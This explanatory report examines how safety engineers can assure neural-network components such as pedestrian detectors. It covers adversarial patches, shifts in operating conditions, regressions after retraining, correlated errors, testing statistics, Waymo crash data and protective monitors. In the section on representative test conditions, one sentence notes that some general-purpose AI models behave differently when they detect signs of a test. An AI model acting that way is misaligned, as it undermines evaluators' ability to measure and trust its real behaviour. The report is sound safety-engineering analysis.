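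Other adaptive systems, such as gain tables, are mostly easier to read than neural networks. Each number in a Bayesian network is the probability of a named event given other named events. A genetic algorithm that only chooses three gains for a standard controller produces a result as readable as a hand-made design, but one that assembles a circuit or program from small pieces may produce a result as opaque as a neural network.

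### Small changes that flip the answer

In any system that sorts inputs into classes, a tiny change can move an input at a boundary into another class. Image classifiers are unusual because so many ordinary inputs are close to a boundary in some direction. For example, suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight equal to 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each pixel by 0.01 is barely visible. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.003, but if each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, they add up and the score moves by 1.

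The worst change is therefore about 316 times as effective as a random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so with five inputs it would be only 2.2. Close to a given image, a real detector often behaves much like a weighted sum, so tests with random noise can look reassuring even when a deliberate search finds failures.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can't adjust individual pixels but can print a pattern. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports how often a detector found people in physical tests with several such patterns:

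| Pattern | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 57% | 42% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 53% | 49% |

These patterns are large enough for anyone to see, but a human observer would still recognise the person. Movement weakened the effect, and in related tests the viewing angle mattered too.

Few pedestrians want to be invisible to cars, and precisely tuned patterns are unlikely to arise by accident, so a carmaker could reasonably argue that such patterns belong in a security case with other deliberate attacks. That argument is less reassuring about fog or glare, which change all the pixels together and not at random. Defences against printed patterns are also hard to judge. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the first common benchmark for them, covers 11 defences, 13 attacks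 and 11 detectors, and identifies four main limitations in earlier evaluations.

An adaptive controller or lookup table with a handful of inputs leaves little room for small changes to add up. It may still have abrupt boundaries, such as ACAS Xu's at 180 degrees, but engineers can list those. However, the example used a weighted sum, not a neural network, and any detector that adds up evidence from 100,000 pixels could have the same weakness, whatever method produced it.

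### Conditions missing from the training data

Training reduces the average error on the training images but does not limit the error on images that look different. *FOUND* (2025) reports the mean average precision of a baseline detector trained on clear daytime scenes. This score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Conditions | Score |
|---|---|
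| Clear day | 48.1 |
| Clear night | 34.4 |
| Foggy day | 32.0 |
| Rainy dusk | 26.0 |
| Rainy night | 12.4 |

*FOUND* proposes a training method for this problem and reports a 2.1% improvement on rainy nights. The same weakness appears in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), where detectors that transferred well to daylight city scenes did worse at night and in glare.

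An average score can also hide a higher risk to one group. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes tests that varied one factor at a time, such as pedestrian size, clothing or weather. In five runs each with adults and children in 50% fog, the detector consistently missed the children and occasionally detected the adults late. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a claim about pedestrians needs separate evidence for children.

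The carmaker can collect the missing data. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a detector trained only on daytime images did extremely poorly at night, and adding artificial night images made from daytime ones helped. The carmaker can also exclude rainy nights from the operating domain, but both remedies work only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

All the other adaptive systems also depend on familiar conditions, but engineers can state and check their limits more easily than the detector's. A fuel table calculated for level flight may be wrong in a steep climb, and the stability proof for the type of network used in the F-15 holds only in the region where the network's fixed functions fit the aircraft. If a gain table covers speeds up to 600 feet per second, the controller can compare the current speed with 600. A similar check on pixel values would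 not detect fog, because every pixel of a foggy image lies within the same range as the pixels of a clear one. The argument that the system works inside stated limits and stays inside them has the same form in both cases, but the evidence for the detector is much weaker.

### Fixing one fault and causing another

Suppose the carmaker adds images of children in fog and retrains the detector. Most weights contribute to many detections, so the changes that help it detect these children also alter the scores for everyone else. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

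Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an image classifier on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then replaced it with a larger network trained on all 1,000. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. About 9.4% of the test images went from wrong to right, but 6.1% went from right to wrong (negative flips). If the errors of the two versions had been unrelated, about 16.6% would have gone from right to wrong, so the new network preserved much of the old behaviour. A training method that rewards agreement with the old network's correct answers reduced negative flips to about 3.5%. This update added categories and started training from scratch, so a narrower repair might introduce fewer new errors.

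Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive models released between 2023 and 2025, all much smaller than today's leading ones. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each comparison included 43 to 125 that the old version had solved, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of these. On a quiz question about the loudest animal on Earth, one old version correctly answered blue whale, and its successor answered howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signs of these failures, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, and found none that worked for every task and update.

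Ordinary software has this problem too, and its name, "regression", comes from the software industry. Programmers rerun old tests after each change, and engineers can do the same with a detector, comparing its outputs with the old version's. But programmers can often work out which functions a change affects and concentrate on those. After retraining, any output may have changed, so engineers have to collect much of the old evidence again.

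Changing one entry in a lookup table affects only the outputs near that entry. In a Bayesian network, the effects of a changed probability can spread further, but they follow links that engineers can see. By contrast, a new run of a genetic algorithm may produce an entirely different design. An adaptive controller can continuously lose settings that worked, since the gains it learns for one flight condition may replace those that suited another. Kurd and Kelly tried to rule this out by requiring that learning never spoil a previously valid response.

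### Two detectors that miss the same person

A second detector seems an easy way to make the car safer. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if each misses a fraction p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two detectors' errors have a correlation of only 0.07, both will miss the same pedestrian in about 8 cases out of 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.3, in about 31. Networks are likely to have correlated errors because developers train them on similar data with similar designs, and because some images are hard for any detector.

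Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which are from the same family, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, counting false detections, and at least one was wrong on 23.2%, so they shared about 63% of their errors. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1% of objects and at least one was wrong on 32.2%, so they shared only about 22%. Choosing different designs helped but did not make the errors independent. The error rates of FCOS and SSD averaged 19.6%, so independent errors would have coincided on at most 3.9% of objects, rather than 7.1%.

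Training networks to fail independently is difficult too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes networks trained to read handwritten characters, with a penalty for shared errors. The correlation between their errors fell below 0.3, but the networks still failed statistical tests of independence. In one comparison, a correlation of 0.07 was too high to pass.

Language models from different developers can make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that improving the models won't by itself make their errors less correlated.

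Separately written programs by human programmers can also fail together, as Knight and Leveson showed in an experiment cited in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026). Engineers therefore already had reason to measure the independence of redundant software instead of assuming it. Similarly, two lookup tables calculated from the same faulty model would be wrong in the same places, and two controllers designed with the same aerodynamic data would share any errors in that data.

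### How the other systems compare

The table assumes typical uses of each system, and an adaptive controller without a neural network.

| Feature of the detector | Adaptive controller | Bayesian network | Genetic algorithm's design | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples replace a written requirement | No | If it learns from labelled cases | If labelled cases determine the score | Seldom |
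| Parameters have no traceable meaning | No | No | Often | No |
| Tiny changes flip the output | Seldom | Seldom | If it has many inputs | At known boundaries |
| Performance depends on familiar conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A repair causes faults elsewhere | Yes | Along visible links | Yes | Only nearby |
| Separate versions fail together | If they share a model | If they share data | If they share a scoring function | If they share a model |

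Each of the six features appears in at least one other adaptive system. The design produced by a genetic algorithm is most like the detector, and it can have all six if its task is perception.

These features are worse in combination than separately. Opaque weights did little harm in the fuel gauge because engineers had a complete reference to test against. An incomplete requirement would be easier to tolerate in the pedestrian detector if engineers could read its weights and see how it would treat a wheelchair user, but the detector has neither readable weights nor a complete reference.

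### Is the network the problem, or the task?

These difficulties may come from the task of perception in an open world, and be attributed to neural networks because developers use them for that task. Thomas and Conrad note that detecting and classifying obstacles is hard to formalise, which is why developers turn to machine learning. Testing the same technology on a different task could help separate the two explanations.

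Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use "systematic task complexity" for the difficulty of modelling everything relevant to a function and its setting. They judge that recognising traffic signs to warn about the speed limit involves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians for urban automated driving. A network could do either job, but only speed-limit signs have an official design. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They trace it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Of these three causes, only the system's complexity depends much on whether it contains a network.

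*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a design for driverless freight trains in which two channels detect obstacles, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. All images that take the same path through the conventional channel's code receive the same classification, so engineers can group images by path, and structural coverage is meaningful for that channel. But fog, sandstorms and snow can corrupt the images for both channels, so bad weather remains a common cause of failure for the two, even though only one uses a neural network.

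A pedestrian detector without a neural network would still need much of the same safety argument. If programmers defined a pedestrian as an upright shape between one and two metres tall with two moving legs, engineers could trace this rule to the code and test every branch, but the detector would still miss wheelchair users and small children. The safety case would have to show that the rule covers everyone who might be on the road, that the test images represent those people, and that the detector works in fog and glare. If there were a second detector, the safety case would also have to show that the two seldom miss the same person. The reasoning behind DO-178C starts from a complete set of requirements, and replacing the network with hand-written rules doesn't supply one.

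The task thus explains most of the trouble with examples, unfamiliar conditions and shared failures, and the large number of inputs explains much of the sensitivity to small changes. The loss of traceability and the side effects of retraining depend more on the technology. A reviewer can read the programmers' rule and notice before any test that it excludes wheelchair users. An engineer can then change the rule and trace which other detections depend on it. With the trained detector, engineers can find the same omission only through testing or an accident, and after retraining they must test again to find out what else changed.

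## What can testing and operating experience show about either kind of system?

Engineers can test a retrained detector without knowing anything about its weights, just as they can test an autopilot without reading its code. They run the system, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in future. This method doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so it is the part of the safety argument most likely to be the same for all systems, but it is too weak to support the most demanding claims on its own.

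### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ were 3/t, this chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After t failure-free hours, engineers can therefore put a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

λ ≤ 3/t

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. To support a claim of meeting that requirement by testing alone, a system would have to run for 3 × 10⁹ hours (about 340,000 years) without failing. A single failure in that time would raise the testing time needed to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

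In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered ordinary software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. If engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of failing within the next t hours. The airliner requirement isn't excessive either, since by their figures a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of the kind it limits in 30 years.

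Aviation authorities responded by relying on the evidence that DO-178C requires rather than asking for a failure probability for software. Much of that evidence is missing or weaker for a neural network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore expect machine learning to make safety cases rely more on testing. The statistical limit is the same for both kinds of software, but it weakens the argument for a network more.

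Small tests can mislead even when the claim is modest. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) warns against approving a controller solely because its success rate in a limited number of simulated landings exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 90% and a controller lands safely 19 times out of 20. Its observed rate is 95%, but if every true success rate was equally likely before the test, the probability that the true rate exceeds 90% is only about 64%.

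### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities together form the prior. They then give more weight to the rates that make the test results likely. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

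Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. For example, engineers might state only that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Zhao and colleagues proved what this worst case looks like. With no failures, it assumes that a system that meets the goal only just does so, with a failure rate of exactly ε, and that any other system is only just worse than the required rate p, which makes it as hard as possible for testing to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, then after t failure-free hours

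confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

The table shows how many failure-free hours the developers need to reach 95% confidence if they aimed for a failure rate one-tenth of the required rate (ε = p/10).

| Prior confidence θ | Required rate: 1 in 10,000 hours | Required rate: 1 in 10⁹ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 hours | 373,000 years |
| 80% | 17,300 hours | 198,000 years |
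| 90% | 8,300 hours | 95,000 years |
| 94% | 2,100 hours | 24,000 years |

For the modest requirement, good prior evidence greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. For the airliner requirement, testing is impractical unless the engineers were already almost 95% confident. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same pattern with a different kind of prior. Engineers who test for a thousand hours can justify a median time to failure of a million hours only if they essentially believed that figure before they started.

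In the first row, the Bayesian method requires more testing than the simple 3/t rule, which gives 30,000 hours and 340,000 years. The simple rule's 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this system meets the requirement.

### A framework for deep networks

For conventional software, prior confidence might come from formal proofs or a strict development process. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, adapt this reasoning to a frozen network. Their main measure is the probability that the network misclassifies a randomly chosen input from service. They first use evidence from development to gain some confidence that this probability is low, then use conservative Bayesian inference to raise that confidence with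 operating data.

They divide the error into three parts to connect the first step to development. Some error is unavoidable because the right answer is uncertain, as when two annotators label the same image differently. A second part arises if no network of the chosen design could represent the best possible classifier. The rest arises if training fails to find the best network of that design. Work on the data, the design or the training should reduce the corresponding part of the error, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say by how much.

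They do show how formal verification could supply a number. Suppose a tool proves that the network gives the same, correct label throughout a small neighbourhood of each test input. Suppose also that 99.9% of the inputs in service will fall in one of these neighbourhoods. The error rate is then at most 0.001. The tool might have a fault, or the true label might change within a neighbourhood, so the engineers are only 90% confident in this bound. If the required error rate is 0.003, they need about 370 correct classifications in service to reach 95% confidence. Without the proof, the simple rule would require about 1,000.

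This works for a network with one input, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, and perhaps for a fuel gauge. It would fail for the pedestrian detector. If each neighbourhood allows every pixel to change by 1% of its range, almost no new street photographs will fall inside one, so the proofs would put no useful limit on the error rate.

The operating data must also come from a fixed network and a constant mix of inputs, with each input independent of the last. Zhao and colleagues think dependence between inputs has little effect when failures are rare, though they want more research on this. That may be reasonable for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which has to act only occasionally. But a car's camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce 370 in about 12 seconds, probably all of the same few pedestrians.

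Researchers had already used conservative Bayesian inference for conventional systems such as nuclear protection software, so none of this inference is specific to neural networks. The framework changes where the prior comes from, and there is not yet a good way to obtain a strong prior for a perception network.

### The same system in the same conditions

Every estimate of this kind assumes that the system tested is the one in service and that the test conditions represent service conditions.

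Representative test conditions matter because a failure rate depends on both the system and its environment. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 1% of the test encounters are in fog, its overall miss rate is about 2 in 10,000. In a city where 10% of encounters are in fog, the same detector's miss rate is about 11 in 10,000. Conventional software has the same problem, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability estimate from one environment to another. Some general-purpose AI models add a further complication because they behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

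The records also have to contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when to overrule a car's planned movement. Four errors in 50,000 decisions might be tolerable if all four were needless interventions, but much less so if they were missed dangers. If the log doesn't record which they were, even an analysis meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Even a detailed log may not show whether braking was necessary, because when the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

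Online learning breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. The earlier example of a controller with a single gain and a delayed actuator was stable with a gain of 4.24 but not with one above 5.07. A thousand hours of safe flight at 4.24 are almost no evidence of how it will behave after noise has pushed the gain to 5.1. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if the probability of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest, starting from the internal states that the system could have reached by then. This requires even more testing than when the probability is constant, and they already considered the testing for that case infeasible.

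Engineers can partly solve this problem by resetting the controller to the same state after every flight, discarding what it has learned. They can then treat whole flights as repeated trials of one system, which includes the learning rule. After 3,000 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 flights. This method works equally well whether the controller adjusts three gains or 300 weights. However, the controller loses any benefit from learning across flights, and the bound applies only to the mix of flights in the sample, which would include very few with wing damage.

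A simple, fixed safety subsystem might instead catch nearly all the dangerous failures. Zhao and colleagues' study of autonomous vehicles suggests that a constant failure rate might then be a reasonable first approximation even while the learned parts change. It is only an approximation because new behaviour in the learned parts can produce failures that the subsystem handles less well.

### A new version after every retraining

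A frozen network satisfies the assumption until its developers retrain it. The new version has no operating record, and the old record is relevant only if engineers can argue that the two versions are similar enough.

Software engineers face this problem whenever they fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, and that apparently the only way to rule out such an increase is to run the corrected program for a long time. Repeated fixing also brings diminishing returns. In one set of test data they analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

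Engineers still don't want to discard the old record. Suppose they know that the old version was ten times better than required, and they are 90% confident that the new version is no worse. A longer record of the old version can't remove the remaining 10% of doubt, because that doubt is about the update. To reach 95% confidence, they need the failure-free hours in the 90% row of the table. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could accumulate 8,300 hours in a day, but the 95,000 years for the airliner requirement would take a fleet of that size 95 years for every release.

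In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use similar assumptions to calculate how much old evidence counts after a change in context. In their example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer conditions, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. That drop supports 90% confidence that the vehicle will be no less safe in summer. With the other values they chose, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. They leave software updates to future work.

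The claim that a network is no worse than before is harder to justify after an update than after a change of season. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but a better average score on test images is weak evidence about rare, dangerous failures, since retraining can introduce new ones that barely affect the average. The claim is often easier to support for conventional software, because engineers can keep each change small and show which functions it can affect. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this, but caution that it works only when the interactions between parts are simple. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

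Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit in service is already safe enough, and that the design will meet its safety target over its lifetime without needing changes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) doubts that developers can show this for self-driving cars that use machine learning. It proposes that developers instead show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, and use feedback from service to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly. The public would bear some of the risk while that happens.

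### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the most operating evidence about a safety-critical system built on neural networks. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human figures.

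| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance alone can't plausibly explain these differences, but the intervals don't cover errors in the comparison itself. For example, some human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in the injury figures in the last row. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

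An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, also found a large reduction in crashes. The study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers counted 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval is 59% to 75%, assuming the human rate is exact. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

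Waymo's totals combine all its software and hardware releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, so about four-fifths of the present total has been added since that analysis. To judge whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on a safety case and a set of tests that it applies to each candidate before release.

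The pooled record is therefore stronger evidence about Waymo's process for producing releases than about the release now on the road. A safety argument based on it is partly an argument from that process, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such arguments can support. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe releases, this is about 95%. The calculation also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

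At the human rate of 58 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before engineers could be 95% confident, from its own record alone, that it is no worse than human drivers. To show an 80% reduction, it would need about 70 million such miles. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a release could realistically reach 14 million miles if it stays in service long enough.

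Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result about them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that driverless cars might eventually have one fatal event per 10 billion miles. Showing this by the simple rule would take 30 billion miles without a death, about 110 times Waymo's total. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of the three billion needed for the airliner requirement. All these figures would be the same for a driverless car that used no neural networks.

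## Which protective methods carry over to neural networks, and where do they fail?

When testing can't show that a component is reliable enough, engineers can arrange the rest of the system so that the component's failures do less harm. Five methods for doing this are especially useful for adaptive systems, because engineers can apply them without understanding how the adaptive part works inside. They do need to know other things:

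| Method | What engineers need to know |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis at system level | What the rest of the system does in response to each possible output |
| Back-to-back comparison | What a trusted system would do with the same inputs |
| Hard limits on outputs or learning | Which outputs are safe in each situation |
| Run-time monitor | A measurable sign of danger that appears early enough to act on |
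| Switching to a simpler controller | The states from which the simpler controller can recover |

Whether a method carries over to a neural network depends mostly on whether engineers can still get this knowledge for the tasks they give networks.

### Hazard analysis without the code

Hazard analysis traces how a component's wrong, late or missing output would affect the rest of the system. An excessive rudder command is equally dangerous whether three gains or 300 weights produced it, so this part of the analysis is the same for any controller.

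It can also show that a component matters less than it seems to. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, give the example of a car in which a separate function prevents collisions. Adaptive cruise control is then not a safety function, and a network that performs it badly will mainly trigger collision avoidance too often. They class this as a reliability problem, which usually requires less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. That seems right for a chemical plant that can shut down safely, but less so for a car, because braking hard for no reason could cause a lorry behind to hit it.

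Engineers can continue the analysis into a conventional software component and ask which faults in the code would produce the dangerous output, but with a neural network they have to stop at its boundary or look for causes of another type. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, look for causes in the surroundings. They study an automated parking system that detects obstacles with a neural network. They use a fault tree to trace the events that lead to a collision with a pedestrian, and link each event to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting, rain and speed.

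The analysis identifies sensible conditions but doesn't determine their limits, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits by fitting decision trees to simulation results. Two of the published rules conflict if read literally. For the same light and visibility, one excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h from the operating domain, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a certain rate. Engineers would have to review such rules as carefully as any other learned result.

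### Comparison and the errors it hides

Back-to-back comparison needs only inputs and outputs. Rushby analysed a close relative, the self-checking pair, in which two copies of a controller run together and a checker raises an alarm if they disagree. Model checking showed that three assumptions are needed to guarantee that the pair either works correctly or raises the alarm: two faulty copies never give the same output, different inputs always lead to different outputs, and any input that both copies share is correct.

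Comparing a network with a trusted system involves similar assumptions about shared errors and inputs. Suppose a carmaker runs its pedestrian detector beside an older one on images of 10,000 pedestrians. The old detector misses 200 people and the network misses 100, including 60 that the old one also misses. Engineers examine the 180 cases where the two disagree and find 140 improvements and 40 new errors. The comparison doesn't reveal the 60 people both detectors missed, who account for most of the network's misses.

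This may not matter much for a controller that replaces a trusted one, because the old controller's record shows that its remaining errors are tolerable. A pedestrian detector may have no predecessor that good. Agreement with it is then weak evidence, and engineers need labelled images to judge the disagreements.

### Learning within fixed bounds

If engineers know that more than 10 degrees of rudder is dangerous at a certain speed, a few lines of conventional code can cut every larger command to 10 degrees. They can verify those lines thoroughly without needing to know how the controller chose the command.

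Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, build safety limits into the network. Their "safety critical artificial neural network" (SCANN) combines a neural network with fuzzy rules, whose categories have gradual boundaries, so an engine speed can be partly "low" and partly "high". Because the rules use meaningful terms, engineers can read them and attach constraints from hazard analysis.

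A simplified fuel controller with two rules shows how the limits survive learning. When the engine speed is low, the fuel flow is y₁, which must stay between 0.2 and 0.5 kilograms per second. When the speed is high, it is y₂, which must stay between 0.6 and 0.9. At a speed that counts as 70% low and 30% high, the controller blends the two:

fuel flow = 0.7y₁ + 0.3y₂

Learning can move y₁ and y₂ only within their ranges, so the fuel flow at this speed always lies between 0.32 and 0.62. Engineers can claim this without knowing the training data, the learning algorithm or the current values of y₁ and y₂. Within these bounds, the controller might still waste fuel, or swing between 0.32 and 0.62 several times a second, unless engineers add further limits to prevent it.

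This is a strong argument if the bounds are right, but Kurd and colleagues later described two problems with them. First, SCANN's bounds stay fixed while it learns, so unexpected conditions can suddenly invalidate them. In their jet engine example, normal operation calls for a 6.6% margin against surge (a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine) and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. To avoid an imminent collision, a 1% margin and a temperature of 1,730 °C might be acceptable. A controller restricted to the normal bounds would protect the engine but withhold thrust that could save the aircraft.

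Kurd and colleagues proposed that the system should assess its risks during operation and derive new bounds. The safety argument would then depend on the model that predicts those risks, and they acknowledged that errors in this model could introduce new risks.

Engineers also find it impractical to determine such detailed bounds for controllers with several inputs. If each input has three categories and every combination needs its own rule, two inputs require 9 rules and ten inputs require 59,049. This difficulty comes from the number of inputs, so a conventional adaptive controller with a separate limit for each combination would have it too.

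Output limits don't help with the pedestrian detector, because its most dangerous output, "nobody there", is also the correct output for most images.

### Switching to a controller that engineers trust

Engineers can also let the adaptive controller run freely until the machine approaches danger, then switch to a certified controller. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes one such design, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. The untrusted controller operates inside an envelope that the certified controller can protect. A run-time monitor tracks the value of a Lyapunov function, and the certified controller takes over when that value reaches a set limit.

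The one-gain example from earlier shows where the guardrail has to be. Let the deviation x follow dx/dt = 2x + u, where the actuator can supply a control u of at most 6 in either direction. A simple trusted controller applies u = −5x up to that limit. It can recover from any deviation smaller than 3, but beyond that even full force is too weak to bring x back.

The monitor checks x ten times a second. In the worst case, the untrusted controller pushes the wrong way with full force between two checks, so that dx/dt = 2x + 6. To be sure that x is still below 3 at the next check, the monitor must switch controllers whenever it finds a deviation above

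6e^(−0.2) − 3 ≈ 1.91

Here the guardrail is a limit on x²/2, equivalent to a limit on the size of x. The calculation uses no information about the untrusted controller, which could be a network with any weights or a program that picks commands at random. However, the threshold depends heavily on the monitor's speed. With only three checks a second, it falls to about 0.08, and the untrusted controller would seldom be in charge.

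Winther and Fredriksen list the claims that engineers must support when AI takes over from an existing controller and there is no separate safety system. The monitor must detect that the machine has left its bounds and hand over control before the machine becomes unsafe. The existing controller must then be able to avoid an unsafe state. Neither the AI nor the monitor may cause the existing controller to fail. None of these claims concerns the learning algorithm, so, as Winther and Fredriksen point out, it doesn't matter whether the AI keeps learning in service. For a machine that fits this design, engineers no longer need to prove that every adaptation is harmless, which was the hardest part of the argument for online learning.

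The equation may not describe a damaged aircraft. If damage changes it to dx/dt = 4x + u, the trusted controller can recover only from deviations below 1.5, but the monitor still does not switch to that controller until the deviation reaches 1.91. Worse damage could leave the trusted controller unable to stabilise the aircraft at all. Rushby suggests removing the guardrail when the aircraft is damaged, but something then has to determine that it really is damaged.

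### A monitor that might be perfect

The monitor for a damaged aircraft gives control to the adaptive controller, whereas the monitor in Simplex takes it away. Rushby expects passenger aircraft to use adaptation this way, as a separate mode for emergencies. If the aircraft would otherwise crash, regulators might worry less about the adaptive controller, but they would be extremely concerned about whatever activates it.

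To estimate the risk, Rushby uses a result that Littlewood and Rushby (2012) derive in full in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They started from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the channel was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

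Littlewood and Rushby call a channel like the second one "possibly perfect". Its probability of perfection is different from its reliability. A monitor that is 99.9% reliable fails about once in 1,000 demands. If a monitor has a 99.9% probability of perfection, about one in 1,000 monitors developed the same way would ever fail.

This difference lets engineers multiply probabilities that they otherwise could not. Two merely reliable channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands, much as two pedestrian detectors miss the same people. But a monitor is either perfect or imperfect across all demands, so once engineers know the probability that it is imperfect, a failure of the main channel on one demand doesn't change that probability. If they also assume, as the worst case, that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the main channel does, the probability that both fail on a given demand is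 at most P_A × P_B, where P_A is the probability that the main channel fails and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

Both channels may still share a sensor, or a misunderstanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes. They consider C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system, which gives

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

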